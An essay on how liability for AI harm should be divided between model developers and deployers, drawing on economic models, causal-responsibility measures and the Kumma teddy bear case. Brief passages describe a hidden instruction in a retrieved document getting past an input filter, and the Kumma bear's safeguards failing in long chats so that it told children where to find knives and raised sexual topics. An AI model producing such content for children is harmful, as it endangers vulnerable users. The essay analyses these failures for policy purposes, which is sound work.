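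The developer can foresee that if it improves the model, its customers will stop filtering and the amount it pays for its half of the harm will rise from $5 million to $12.5 million. It therefore turns down a $300,000 improvement that would have prevented $5 million of harm if customers had kept filtering.

Negligence does better because a careful firm owes no damages. If the developer took care, a deployer that skipped its filter would be the only careless firm, so it would save $250,000 but owe $500,000. A developer that skipped the improvement while its customers filtered would save $300,000 and owe millions. But the courts have to set the right standard for both firms. If they judged the developer by the harm at a single deployer, they would not require the improvement, and the total would rise back to $22.5 million. Negligence also leaves the remaining $5 million of harm with the injured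 users, so a careful firm has no reason to sell less in risky settings. Strict liability would give it one.

Darapaneni and colleagues apply Shavell's reasoning to AI supply chains and conclude that a party that faces no liability will tend to invest too little. They give the example of a human supervisor who approves an agent's last step and can be held liable, while the designer of the memory component that caused the error cannot. The equal split suggests that parties may still invest too little even when each faces some liability.

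Legal economists have found similar problems with more refined ways of sharing a loss. *The Uneasy Case of Multiple Injurers' Liability* (2014) examines strict liability that charges each injurer in proportion to its contribution to the harm. It finds that, depending on the kind of precaution, injurers may free-ride (rely on each other's precautions) or engage in rent-seeking (spend money to gain at each other's expense). Guttel and co-authors find that sharing can also produce too much care, particularly when precautions have a fixed cost, as setting up a test programme does. There are then two stable outcomes, one efficient and one with excessive care. Both firms would be better off in the efficient one, but each may choose excessive care because that is safer when it can't be sure what the other will do.

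### When one firm can rely on the other

A firm's incentive to free-ride depends on how the two firms' efforts combine. In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, Varian treats reliability as a public good, which benefits everyone no matter who provides it. He distinguishes cases where reliability depends on the total effort, the lowest effort (the "weakest link") or the highest effort (the "best shot").

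A model and an independent filter are close to the total-effort case, since work on either one lowers the residual rate. The more one firm does, the less the other gains from doing more, so each would prefer that the other do the work. Layers that miss the same requests are closer to the best-shot case. If the filter misses everything that the model misses, the better layer alone determines the residual rate, and money spent on the worse layer is wasted unless that layer becomes the better one.

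The weakest-link case fits a product that an attacker can enter by either of two routes, each guarded by a different firm. For example, the deployer might guard the documents that an assistant retrieves while the developer guards typed messages. Neither firm can rely on the other's precautions, but neither gains much by being more careful than the other, because attackers will use the easier route. The same two firms could therefore free-ride on each other's precautions against one kind of attack but not against another.

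Adding layers can make free-riding worse. Cheng (2005), in *Redundancy and Reliability*, shows that a system involving people can become less reliable as redundancy increases, because each person relies on the others. This result is theoretical and separate from the evidence on how people behave when they know someone else will check their work.

### A minimum standard for the downstream firm alone

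Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, studied what happens when a regulator sets a minimum safety level somewhere in this chain. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the work in July 2026. Their game has a developer and a downstream firm that adapts the developer's model for a particular market, and it runs in five steps:

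1. The regulator announces a minimum safety level for the developer, the downstream firm or both.
2. The two firms settle how they will share the revenue.
3. The developer invests and brings the model to some level of safety.
4. The downstream firm sees that level and either adds to it or gives up. If it gives up, both firms earn nothing.
5. The finished product earns revenue, which the firms share as agreed.

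In the simplest version, safety is a single number that starts at zero, and revenue equals the final level of safety. Each firm's cost is the square of the amount it adds, so every further step is more expensive than the one before. Let s₀ be the level after the developer's move and s₁ the final level. If the firms share revenue equally, their profits are:

Developer: ½s₁ − s₀²

Downstream firm: ½s₁ − (s₁ − s₀)²

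Without regulation, each firm adds 0.25, because any further safety would cost it more than its half of the extra revenue. The final safety level is 0.5, and each firm earns 0.188.

Now suppose the regulator requires the downstream firm's product to reach 0.49, slightly below the level it reaches without the rule. The rule makes the product less safe, because the downstream firm must now reach 0.49 whatever level it starts from, and the developer can stop investing. The downstream firm then has to add the whole 0.49 at a cost of 0.240. Its half of the revenue is 0.245, so it stays in the market and keeps a profit of 0.005. The developer gives up 0.005 in revenue, saves its entire cost of 0.063, and earns 0.245.

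The drop can be larger. The table adds two more levels for the downstream firm, 0.38 and 1, worked out from the same equations.

| Minimum level | Developer adds | Downstream firm adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Downstream firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.38 for the downstream firm | 0 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.190 | 0.046 |
| 0.49 for the downstream firm | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
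| 1 for the downstream firm | 0.29 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.414 | 0 |
| 0.5 for the developer, 1 for the downstream firm | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, Laufer compares the downstream-only rule to one that makes restaurants inspect every ingredient but places no duties on their suppliers. The suppliers could relax their own quality controls, knowing that every restaurant must do a final inspection.

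A "weak" minimum in this work is one at or below the level the firms would reach anyway. In the example, a weak minimum reduces safety only when it is between 0.375 and 0.5. A minimum below 0.375 changes nothing, because the developer would lose more revenue by cutting its effort than it would save. Laufer and colleagues also find that a minimum for the developer alone never reduces safety. Gizmodo's headline about the work, *Weak AI Regulation Is Worse Than No Regulation, Researchers Claim* (Yildirim, 2026), is therefore broader than the result.

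Weak rules can backfire even when the downstream firm can bargain for a larger share of the revenue. Laufer and colleagues simulated 49,686 games in which the firms divided the revenue after learning the rule. They tried three standard ways of choosing the split, such as maximising the firms' combined profit, and some weak rules backfired under all three. They also proved a more general result for a version in which the firms invest in performance as well as safety. If costs rise with the square of investment, as in the example, and both firms would invest in both qualities without regulation, some weak safety minimum for the downstream firm will backfire. A minimum can't backfire if the firms would provide no safety without it, because there is no safety to lose.

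### When stronger rules leave both firms better off

A strict minimum for the downstream firm alone can raise safety. If that minimum is 1, the developer has to contribute 0.29, because otherwise the downstream firm would drop out and both would earn nothing. But the developer contributes only enough to prevent this, so the downstream firm makes no profit. A small homework firm in this position would have little money to handle complaints or survive a bad year.

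If the regulator also requires the developer to reach 0.5, the final level is again 1, but each firm earns 0.250, a third more than without regulation. The firms can't achieve this simply by agreeing to it, because the downstream firm moves last and would gain by breaking the agreement. Once the developer has invested 0.5, the downstream firm does best by adding only 0.25 instead of the promised 0.5. It then earns 0.313, while the developer earns 0.125, less than without the agreement. The developer foresees this and doesn't make the larger investment.

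The two minimums remove this temptation. Laufer and colleagues call regulation a "commitment device" in such cases because each firm can spend more knowing that the other must too. They suggest that this might help explain why some companies publicly ask for regulation. A contract could in principle have the same effect if each firm could check what the other had spent or achieved, but that is hard when neither can test the other's layer properly.

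Minimum safety levels have to suit the product. In the game, a minimum that is too high drives the firms out of the market, and one that is too low may make the product less safe. The game's regulator knows what each firm's precautions cost and can measure safety without error. Real regulators would have to set minimums for thousands of products with different users.

### Assumptions that could reverse the result

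The developer in this game can cut its effort because the downstream firm has no other supplier. If the downstream firm could earn its old profit of 0.188 with a rival developer's model, the first developer could no longer leave it with 0.005. At a minimum of 0.49, the developer would have to invest slightly more than 0.25 to keep its customer, which would give the developer a profit of 0.182. It would earn more by investing as it did before, so safety would stay at 0.5. Competition between developers could therefore prevent the minimum from backfiring, as long as customers can switch easily and can tell which model is safer.

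The deployer must also be able to make up for safety work the developer skips. A deployer that rents a model cannot retrain it to refuse more requests, and the deployer's filter may miss the same requests the model fails to refuse. If adding safety is very expensive for the deployer, the developer can't cut its own effort as much without driving the deployer out of the market. The game also leaves out liability, so a developer that cuts its effort never has to pay an injured user.

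Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, studied a market with one developer and several competing deployers and found no backfiring. His example is a group of travel agencies that use the same AI model to answer customers. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency bears the cost. Both the developer and the agencies can reduce such accidents by collecting safety data and training on it. An agency's cost for each sale, including both production and accidents, is

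a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β

where n is the amount of safety data that the developer uses and k is the amount that the agency adds. The exponent ρ, between 0 and 1, discounts the developer's data because it is less relevant to the agency's business. The constant a covers production and the accidents that further safety data can't prevent, b measures the cost of the preventable ones, and β governs how quickly they fall as the data grows.

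Each agency wants a set total amount of protection and adds whatever the developer has not supplied. If it wants 100 units and the developer's data provides 30, the agency adds 70. If the developer raises its contribution to 60, the agency adds only 40, and the product is no safer. Total protection rises only once the developer supplies more than 100. This is also free-riding, but here the deployer relies on the developer.

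The developer pays for no accidents, but it still has a reason to invest in safety because it can charge more for a model that saves its customers money. Its return grows with the number of customers, as in the example with fifty deployers. But it bargains with each customer separately and receives only part of the saving. In that example, it would need to collect more than 6% of the $5 million saving through higher fees to justify spending $300,000. Tsoy finds that the developer may underinvest for this reason. The deployers as a group would be willing to pay for more safety, but bargaining separately over fees doesn't produce it.

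In Tsoy's version, a minimum standard for deployers never lowers total investment. A standard below what deployers already do changes nothing, and a higher one makes them do more without reducing the developer's investment. Laufer and colleagues get a different result, which Tsoy attributes to their cost function and to their not modelling competition and bargaining directly. The timing of payment probably matters as well. In Tsoy's version, the firms negotiate fees after the developer has invested, so a developer that leaves more work to its customers has to charge them less. In Laufer and colleagues' game, the firms fix the revenue shares before investing, and the developer keeps its share even if it does nothing.

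### Can the burden rest downstream?

Tsoy also considers what happens if the law moves part of the deployers' existing liability to the developer. The developer raises its fees to cover the new cost, so safety and profits stay the same. On this view, a legislature could leave all the liability with deployers without reducing safety or profits, since deployers would pay the developer for any safety worth having.

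This depends on two strong conditions. The developer and each deployer must be able to bargain over the deployer's safety investment as well as the fee, and each must be able to pay for the harm assigned to it. A homework firm with $50,000 will not spend $250,000 to avoid damages it couldn't pay. Moving liability from such a firm to a solvent developer increases the total damages the two firms would pay. In Tsoy's version, this extra liability raises safety if accidents are largely preventable, but it can lower safety if they aren't, because it makes the whole business less profitable.

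Heavy liability for the deployer can also affect the developer through lost sales. *AI Model Design and Physician Liability* (2026) analyses a game between an AI company and a physician. The company's tool works less well for disadvantaged patients, and the physician is liable if relying on it leads to the wrong treatment for one of them. As liability rises, the physician at first uses the tool less for these patients, so a rule meant to protect them reduces their access to it. Once liability passes a threshold, the company shifts investment towards accuracy for this group, and the physician uses the tool more for them again.

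This supports downstream liability only if the liability is high enough to change what the developer does. A developer might respond if thousands of schools stopped buying products built on its model, but it would hardly notice one homework firm leaving the market. Until the developer responds, users lose a product that may have been useful to them.

### The spending data that nobody has published

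These results come from algebra and simulation, not data from real firms. Laufer writes that his game does not measure the effect of any existing law or show whether policymakers should use liability, audits or taxes. Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks and assumes that all deployers have similar costs, that regulators enforce their rules perfectly and that more safety data never makes a model less useful. The last assumption would fail if, for example, more safety data made a chemistry tutor refuse ordinary homework questions.

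The two theories predict different outcomes if a regulator sets a safety minimum for deployers slightly below what most of them already achieve. Laufer and colleagues expect developers to cut their safety spending, while Tsoy expects no change. To test these predictions, a researcher would need the developers' safety budgets before and after the rule, the deployers' spending on filters and testing, and the fees that passed between them.

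Published attack success rates can't replace spending figures. A developer could cut its safety budget by a fifth and still report a lower rate than last year because its training methods had improved. Budgets would also be hard to interpret, since the same testers may work on weapons, cyberattacks and children's safety, and a deployer's filter may come bundled with its hosting.

Cloud hosts could help with part of the question because they run many of the filters and could check whether customers loosen their settings after switching to a safer model. If most customers leave their settings alone, the developer has less reason to fear that improving its model will make them drop their filters.

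## Arguments for dividing a loss after both layers have failed

Once the girl is in hospital, a rule for dividing the loss can't change what either company spent on protecting her, though it can still affect what companies spend on protecting other children. Her parents, the developer and the homework firm will also argue about what is fair, and they will probably start with who caused the injury. When both layers have failed, the answer is usually that both companies did, which doesn't settle how much of the $300,000 each should pay.

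### Why causation does not give shares

The girl would have been safe if either the model had refused or the filter had blocked the output, so each failure was necessary for her injury. Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* scores a party's responsibility for an outcome as 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other changes needed to make that party's choice decisive. In an election won 11–0, five other votes would have to switch before any single vote mattered, so each winning voter scores 1/6. In a 5–4 election, every winning vote is already decisive and scores 1. The developer's and deployer's failures were each decisive in the same way, so both score 1, and causation alone gives neither a reason to pay less than the other.

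A filter's miss rate is irrelevant, however, if the filter could never have seen the attack. The insurer's input filter, for example, never read the document that held the hidden instruction. *Apportioning Causal Responsibility of Two Risk Factors for an Adverse Outcome* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule for such cases, under which a factor that made no difference bears 0% of the responsibility, a factor that acted alone bears 100%, and two active factors bear 50% each.

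The deployer may still be responsible even if the filter it installed was not to blame. If a careful insurer would have installed a filter that reads documents, the failure to install one was a necessary cause of the harm. The result depends on whether the court describes the fault as "this filter missed the attack" or "this product had no filter for documents". The second, broader description is better, because otherwise a company could escape responsibility by putting its filter in the wrong place.

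Sometimes neither company's failure was necessary for the harm. Suppose the attacker could have used either a typed message or a document, and each company had left one route open. Closing only one route would not have prevented the harm, so neither company is responsible under the test of whether the harm would have happened without its fault. That can't be right. Chockler and Halpern's method gives each company a responsibility score of 1/2, because if one route were closed, the harm would depend on the other.

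### When many people contributed

The same difficulty arises inside each company. Data workers, testers, managers and the cloud host's engineers all helped shape what the girl read. Nissenbaum described this in 1996 as the problem of many hands. *The Conscience Fallacy* argues that training a model makes the problem worse, because it merges many people's judgements into one artefact.

Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, give the example of 100 fishermen whose lake will die if at least ten of them overfish. Each expects ten others to overfish anyway, so each can say that holding back would have changed nothing. Judged individually, they bear almost no blame for destroying the lake. Friedenberg and Halpern also ask what the group could have done together, and how hard that would have been. The fishermen bear little blame if they had no common language,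 but a lot if they could easily have agreed on a limit. A developer and a large customer already have a contract and people who talk to each other, so they could have arranged a joint test fairly easily. A developer with thousands of small customers has a better excuse, because arranging tests with all of them would have been harder.

Someone who does their part well may still bear some blame. In another of their examples, a committee of seven fails to pass a bill. A member who voted against it gets a blame score of 0.073, while a member with the same beliefs who voted for it gets 0.022 because she could have pressured the others. Similarly, a developer whose testing was sound might bear a little blame for not telling customers which kinds of user its tests left out.

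Somebody has to pay an injured person's hospital bills, so a court needs a way to divide that cost between the developer and the deployer even if their moral blame has no exact shares. Cooper argued in 1968 that blame cannot always be divided among a group's members, just as nobody can assign each ingredient a share of a stew's flavour, and he may be right.

### Control of the layer that failed

The argument from control is that companies should answer for what they could have changed. The developer controlled the model's training and the homework firm controlled its filter settings, so each should answer for its own layer. This argument identifies who should contribute, but gives no way to weigh one failure against the other.

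*Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert, 2026) argues that a larger share should go to the party whose choices were aimed more specifically at the kind of output that did the harm, and which could better foresee that harm. It compares a language model to a die with an enormous number of sides. The developer set the odds but did not choose any particular throw. The homework firm chose an audience of ten- to fourteen-year-olds and accepted a filter with four categories, so on this view it probably owes more.

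Grading responsibility by closeness to the user, as Hilbert does, is biased against deployers, who are nearly always closer and so would nearly always owe more. Luo and colleagues describe a similar bias in online advertising, where a common rule credits a sale to the last advertisement the customer clicked and ignores the earlier ones that made that advertisement effective. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) point out in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* that developers keep control over core parts of the systems they release. They add that once another firm has adapted a model, nobody can cleanly separate the finished product into its original parts. Hilbert can reply that he grades foresight as well as closeness, but then the division depends largely on knowledge rather than control.

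Some people shift responsibility toward deployers by arguing that safety is a property of the deployed system, not the model. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, give the example of a phishing email. The email may be identical to an honest one, and the harm lies in the web page it links to, which the model never receives. *The Conscience Fallacy* makes a similar argument from safety engineering, where safety depends on how all the parts of a system interact.

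Narayanan and Kapoor focus mainly on misuse and accept that their argument is weaker for accidents. They also make exceptions for content that is harmful in any context, such as sexual material involving children. Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replies that some safety measures make sense at the model level and others at the system level. A guide from the Knight First Amendment Institute records the view that developers can prevent certain harmful outputs most efficiently while building the model. The girl's experiment looks like one of these cases. Releasing a toxic gas in a kitchen is dangerous at any age, so the model needed little context to avoid suggesting it. Even where context matters more, the need to test a whole product doesn't show that the company that assembled it should pay for the whole loss.

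### Knowledge of the weakness

Others argue that developers should carry most of the loss because they know most about their models. Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*, advise organisations to take on safety tasks for which they have substantially more information, capability or opportunity than others in the chain. This advice covers work before an accident and does not include a formula for sharing damages. *The Conscience Fallacy* goes further and would require a developer that keeps its training practices closed to prove that its model did not cause a reported harm. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, compare developers to nuclear operators, who remain liable for harm caused by third parties if their own security was inadequate. They conclude that AI companies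 should stay responsible for harm further down the chain, even when others misuse their systems.

But a developer can know a great deal about a model without knowing about a particular weakness in a particular product. Both Wang et al. and Reed et al. doubt that developers can foresee many of the ways customers will use a general-purpose model.

However, a developer need not have foreseen the exact experiment. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) notes that foreseeability concerns the kind of harm, not the precise way it happens, and children can be expected to ask a chatbot about science. The paper also argues that published incidents become part of what a deployer ought to know, so the same reasoning counts against a homework firm that ignored reports of unsafe advice in similar products.

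A rule based on actual knowledge would also reward a company for not looking for misuse. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that developers may prefer not to discover a kind of misuse they can't prevent, because they would then have to release the model knowing about it. Chockler and Halpern suggest judging people by what they should have known, as with a doctor who prescribes a drug without learning that it endangers patients with high blood pressure. This is a good answer, but it requires deciding how much a company should have spent on finding out.

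### Cost of prevention and profit

Darapaneni and colleagues, following Shavell, would place liability on the party that can reduce the expected harm at the lowest cost. Friedenberg and Halpern include cost in their measure of blame. They multiply the reduction in risk that a party could have achieved by (N − c)/N, where c is the extra cost of the precaution and N sets how much that cost counts as an excuse.

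Suppose the developer could have cut the risk of injury by 20 percentage points with a $20,000 test using children's questions, and the deployer could have cut it by the same amount with a $5,000 extra filter category. If N is $100,000, the developer's score is 0.20 × 0.80 = 0.16 and the deployer's is 0.20 × 0.95 = 0.19, so they split the loss almost equally. If N is $25,000, the scores are 0.04 and 0.16, and the deployer owes four times as much as the developer. Only N differs between the two calculations, so the division depends heavily on a moral judgement about how much expense excuses a company.

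Which company had the cheaper precaution also depends on how many products the court considers. Spread over fifty products, the developer's test would cost only $400 per product and become the cheaper precaution. Charging the whole loss to the company with the cheaper precaution would also excuse the other company, which may have skipped a precaution worth taking too. The cost of precautions is therefore more useful for deciding whether a company was careless than for deciding how much it should pay.

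Narayanan and Kapoor offer a different argument, that developers profit from the good uses of AI and so should morally bear some of the social cost of harmful ones, though they see no legal tool to enforce this. Profit is a poor guide to dividing one family's loss. The homework firm may keep $9 of a $10 subscription and pay the developer $1, so the deployer gains far more from that sale. A developer that loses money overall might owe nothing. Much of the benefit may also go to people outside both companies. Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, defends negligence as a rule for developers partly because it takes account of these wider benefits.

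The argument that companies should pay because they profit supports a common fund better than it supports dividing a particular loss. Hilbert describes the American tax on each vaccine dose, which pays for injuries, and a pool that nuclear operators pay into. About 60% of the vaccine fund's awards come through settlements in which the government does not find that the vaccine caused the injury. An AI levy could similarly charge companies according to sales, without treating their profits as a measure of their part in a particular accident.

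### Promises and the case for contract

If the homework firm advertised its product as safe for children, the parents may have relied on that promise and supervised their daughter less. Hilbert says deployers should answer for, among other things, misleading promises and claims that a product suits its purpose. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) argues that nobody can guarantee perfect filtering in general, and that promising it is an ethical failure. It also rejects the excuse that nobody is responsible because perfection is impossible.

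Dividing the loss only by what each company promised would favour companies that promise little. The developer made no promise to the girl, and a younger brother hurt in the same kitchen may never have heard of the product. As an article in Lawfare explains, companies owe a duty of reasonable care to everyone they foreseeably put at risk, even without a contract. A promise can increase a company's share of the loss, but a company shouldn't escape liability just because it made none.

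Dean Ball, in *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, makes the main case for limiting developers' exposure to tort claims (civil claims for harm, such as those alleging negligence). He thinks companies that do business together are best placed to divide foreseeable harms by contract, and that unpredictable lawsuits could hold back useful technology. In his proposal, AI systems would negotiate the terms. The developer might give a florist generous cover and a hospital much less. In exchange, AI companies that took part would be shielded from tort claims. He also considers protecting companies that meet agreed industry practices.

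The weakness of dividing losses by contract is that the injured person never agreed to the contract. Darapaneni and colleagues note that contracts allocate losses between provider and deployer, but not to the person harmed. Ball replies that the contracts could include compensation for third parties and that legislators could set minimum terms. That would answer much of the objection if the minimum were full compensation backed by insurance. The contract would then decide which company paid, and the injured person would lose little by giving up their claim. Without such a minimum, the two companies could agree to terms that leave the injured person to bear the loss.

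Ball accepts that his contracts probably wouldn't cover catastrophes. *Liability for Misuse of Models*, a commentary on his safe-harbour proposal, adds that developers would remain liable if they lost control of a model or caused harm by using it themselves. By contrast, an essay in the magazine Noema argues that AI companies should pay for the harm they cause. It objects that a developer that has done the standard tests is already unlikely to be liable when someone breaks through its safeguards. Abraham and Sharkey, in *Untangling AI Liability*, expect no single rule to suit every use and kind of harm. That seems right, because these arguments apply differently to a kitchen accident and a cyberattack.

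### Four ways to divide the same loss

In the earlier case, the model misses 10% of dangerous requests, the filter misses 20%, and 8% get past both. One request that gets past both causes the $300,000 loss.

Under equal shares, the developer and the deployer each pay $150,000. This fits the finding that both failures were necessary for the loss, but a deployer with a good filter pays as much as one with a poor filter.

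Dividing the loss in proportion to miss rates gives a ratio of 1:2, so the developer pays $100,000 and the deployer $200,000. The party whose layer misses less pays less, but a miss rate doesn't measure care. A filter that misses 20% might be the best on the market, while the developer might have halved its model's miss rate by taking more care.

Another method gives each layer credit for what it prevents. The Shapley value, named after the economist who devised it, adds the parties one at a time in every possible order and averages what each contributes. Starting with no safeguards, the calculation is:

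| | Model added first | Filter added first | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevented by the model | 0.90 | 0.12 | 0.51 |
| Prevented by the filter | 0.02 | 0.80 | 0.41 |
| Total prevented | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

*From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (2021) explains that the method was designed to share gains, but researchers also use it to assign responsibility. Friedenberg and Halpern apply it to blame and report that Ferey and Dehez found it consistent with some court decisions about successive wrongdoers. *Efficient liability assignment under shock propagation* (2026) arrives at the same value by giving more weight to parties that had more opportunities to stop a spreading harm.

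Credit for prevention is different from blame for a failure, though. If the companies split the loss in proportion to their credit, the developer pays about $166,000 and the deployer $134,000, so the company with the better layer pays more. Reversing the proportions would fix this but would not justify the new figures. The credit comes from attacks that the layers stopped, and in the girl's case neither stopped anything. Credit also depends on how much better a layer is than no layer at all, whereas blame depends on how it compares with what a careful company would have provided. If the filter missed everything that the model missed, it would add no protection to the product but still receive a credit of 0.40.

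The same averaging makes more sense when applied to the risk that each fault added. Suppose that careful testing alone would have lowered the combined rate from 8% to 3%, careful filtering alone would have lowered it to 6%, and both together to 2%. Faulty testing then adds 4 percentage points if the filtering is careful and 5 if it isn't, an average of 4.5. Faulty filtering adds 1 or 2 points, an average of 1.5, so the developer would owe three times as much as the deployer.

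| Rule | Developer pays | Deployer pays |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | $150,000 | $150,000 |
| In proportion to miss rates | $100,000 | $200,000 |
| In proportion to credit for prevention | $166,000 | $134,000 |
| In proportion to the risk each fault added | $225,000 | $75,000 |

Luo and colleagues' formula, developed for questions such as how much smoking and asbestos each contributed to a worker's lung cancer, gives the same 3:1 ratio. In that example, it assigns 52% of the responsibility to smoking, 46% to asbestos, and the rest to background risk. For the two AI companies, it would assign a quarter to background risk, because 2% of requests would have got through even with careful work. The table nevertheless assumes that the companies compensate the family in full.

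Added risk is the best of the four measures because it holds companies responsible for carelessness, not for the limits of their technology. Its equal split of the harm that required both faults is still a convention. It also requires estimates of how two careful companies would have performed, which few courts will have. Where those estimates are little more than guesses, equal shares are easier to defend than a precise-looking percentage.

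### How particular facts change the division

Suppose the developer had warned customers that it hadn't tested the model's science answers with children. The homework firm could then have added a filter, required an adult's approval or delayed the launch, so it should bear more of the loss, perhaps most of it. A general notice that "outputs may be harmful" should change little, because it gives the firm nothing specific to fix. A warning to the firm also doesn't help the girl unless the firm acts on it.

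If the deployer instead relied on a published test score, the developer's share should rise. For example, the developer might report that the model refused 99% of dangerous requests without mentioning that every tester had posed as an adult. The deployer's weak filtering would then be partly a result of the developer's statement. Luo and colleagues' formula doesn't allow for this, because it assumes that neither factor affects the other. But the deployer's reliance has to be reasonable, and if the score plainly covered only adults, a deployer selling to children should have noticed.

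A deployer's filter can also hide failures from the developer. When the filter replaces a dangerous answer with a fixed message, it protects the user but also prevents a complaint that might have alerted the developer. The deployer shouldn't owe more just because its filter worked, but its share should grow if it noticed hundreds of blocked experiments and told nobody, since the developer might have repaired the weakness. Records of each layer's decisions would help show whether this had happened. *SAFESHIELD* (2026), a design for such records, records failures at each stage separately rather than as a single wrong output. The developer would still have to explain why its own tests of the unfiltered model had missed the problem.

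Insolvency changes who pays without changing who was at fault. If liability is joint and several and the homework firm has only $50,000, the developer pays $250,000 under all four rules, because each assigns the firm more than it has. Friedenberg and Halpern observe that liability then depends on more than blame. The alternative is to leave the shortfall with the girl's family, who had no part in either failure. The developer can fairly object that it is paying for somebody else's failure, but it could have required its customers to carry insurance before selling them access for a children's product.

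## Deployed products in which both the model and the added safeguards failed

A talking teddy bear called Kumma, a real product, failed in a similar way to the invented homework helper. FoloToy, a toymaker in Singapore, sold the bear for $99 and ran it on other companies' language models. The U.S. PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, bought one in 2025 for its fortieth annual report on dangerous toys.

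### The Kumma teddy bear

Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025) describe their tests of four AI toys in *Trouble in Toyland 2025*. They asked the toys about dangerous household objects, drugs, violence and sex, first in short exchanges and then in conversations of ten minutes to an hour. One toy couldn't stay online long enough to test. Two of the others were Miko 3, a small robot on wheels, and Grok, a stuffed rocket from the company Curio that is unrelated to xAI's model of the same name.

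Kumma ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o by default, though its owner could choose another model through a web page. On GPT-4o, the bear told the researchers where to find knives, pills, matches and plastic bags. In short exchanges about mature topics, it tended to give some information and then change the subject, but its safeguards failed in longer ones. After one researcher brought up "kink", the bear explained the subject at length and asked what the user would most like to explore. In sessions of up to an hour, it introduced sexual role-play scenarios that nobody had asked about.

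The researchers got step-by-step instructions for lighting a match from FoloToy's bear after switching it to Mistral Large, a model from the French company Mistral. A court would have to consider this failure separately from those involving OpenAI's model, since the developers are different. OPB's *consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI toys* (2025) mentions the match instructions in its account of why OpenAI suspended FoloToy, but OpenAI's model hadn't produced them.

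Little is known about FoloToy's safeguards. Murray and colleagues say that all the toys had some safeguards, but that FoloToy, unlike some competitors, didn't advertise strong ones. Kumma had no setting for the child's age, whereas the researchers could set the other two toys to age five. It isn't clear from Kumma's replies whether its system prompt mentioned children or whether any filter checked its answers.

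The other toys' behavior suggests that the deployer's layer made a difference. Curio's rocket may have used a similar model, since Curio's privacy terms list OpenAI among the companies that may receive a child's data, but it kept refusing certain topics even in long conversations. Miko 3 retained almost nothing between prompts, which made it duller but safer, because it never had a long conversation in which its safeguards could weaken.

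OpenAI had publicly acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations, so both companies had reason to expect this kind of failure. FoloToy could have limited the length of conversations, and OpenAI could have checked how the weakness affected toys built on its models.

OpenAI suspended FoloToy within days of the report's publication, saying the toymaker had violated its policies. According to Futurism's *Not Playing Around*, FoloToy first withdrew only Kumma, then suspended sales of all its products and promised a company-wide safety audit. In their statements, neither company identified which layer had failed. OpenAI told Fox Business that it monitors developers' use of its models to protect minors (*Watchdog group warns AI teddy bear discusses sexually explicit content, dangerous activities*). But it acted only after an outside group published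 its findings, so its monitoring either missed the researchers' conversations or did not lead to action.

Kumma soon returned to sale, and *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids* reported in December 2025 that its behaviour had improved. Accounts conflict about which model it now used. According to AFP, FoloToy stated on its website that the bear used Coze, a chatbot platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. But Landymore, in *Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them*, reports that FoloToy was still advertising access to OpenAI's GPT-5.1 in March 2026, while OpenAI insisted that the toymaker's access remained revoked. FoloToy's claim may have been false, or the company may have opened another account under a different name. It could also have offered several models, as it had before the suspension.

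When PIRG tested Kumma again in 2026, the bear cut off inappropriate conversations even in longer chats, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026). The product had clearly improved, but without knowing which model was running, nobody outside the companies can tell whether the improvement came from a better model, a better filter or both.

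### Age limits for users and rules for developers

In March 2026, PIRG tested how easily a toymaker could get access to a model. It signed up as a developer with five AI companies, then built chatbots simulating an AI teddy bear on three of their platforms, each in less than 15 minutes. The table combines Landymore's account with NBC News' *Many AI toys claim to use chatbots meant for adults and teens*, which names the three platforms.

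| Company | Its rule on age | What it asked at sign-up | Simulated toy built there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Chatbot users must be 13 | Basic details, such as an email address and credit card | Yes |
| Google | Developers may not build products for minors | Basic details | Yes |
| Meta | Chatbot users must be 13 | Basic details | No |
| xAI | Chatbot users must be 13 | Basic details | No |
| Anthropic | Chatbot users must be 18 | Intended use, and whether the product was for minors | Yes |

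Anthropic was the only company to ask about children at sign-up, but the researchers still built a simulated toy on its platform. Such a question could help with honest but careless firms, because the developer would know whom to warn about weaknesses that affect children and whose traffic to watch more closely, though it can't stop a toymaker that lies. R.J. Cross, who worked on both reports, told Landymore that an AI company should at least want a list of everyone planning a children's product.

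OpenAI replied that it has strict policies on minors, takes action against developers that break them and runs classifiers to help prevent harm. Landymore does not include replies from the other four.

The age limits in the table mostly apply to people who use the companies' own chatbots. OpenAI told Murray and colleagues that nobody under 13 may use any of its models, yet it lets toymakers build products on them for much younger children. Its contract with those firms includes usage policies that make it their job to "keep minors safe". Senator Gillibrand's office (March 2026) raised the same contradiction in a letter to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, and questioned OpenAI's partnership with the toy company Mattel. OPB reports that the first products from that partnership will not be aimed at children under 13.

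There is a reasonable case for treating the two differently, but only if the toymaker adapts the product for children. An ordinary chatbot is made for adults, whereas a toymaker can restrict the subjects, shorten the conversations and add a filter suited to a five-year-old. Four of the five companies could not tell from their sign-up process whether the toymaker did any of this. Cross accuses AI companies of leaving child safety to "unvetted third parties".

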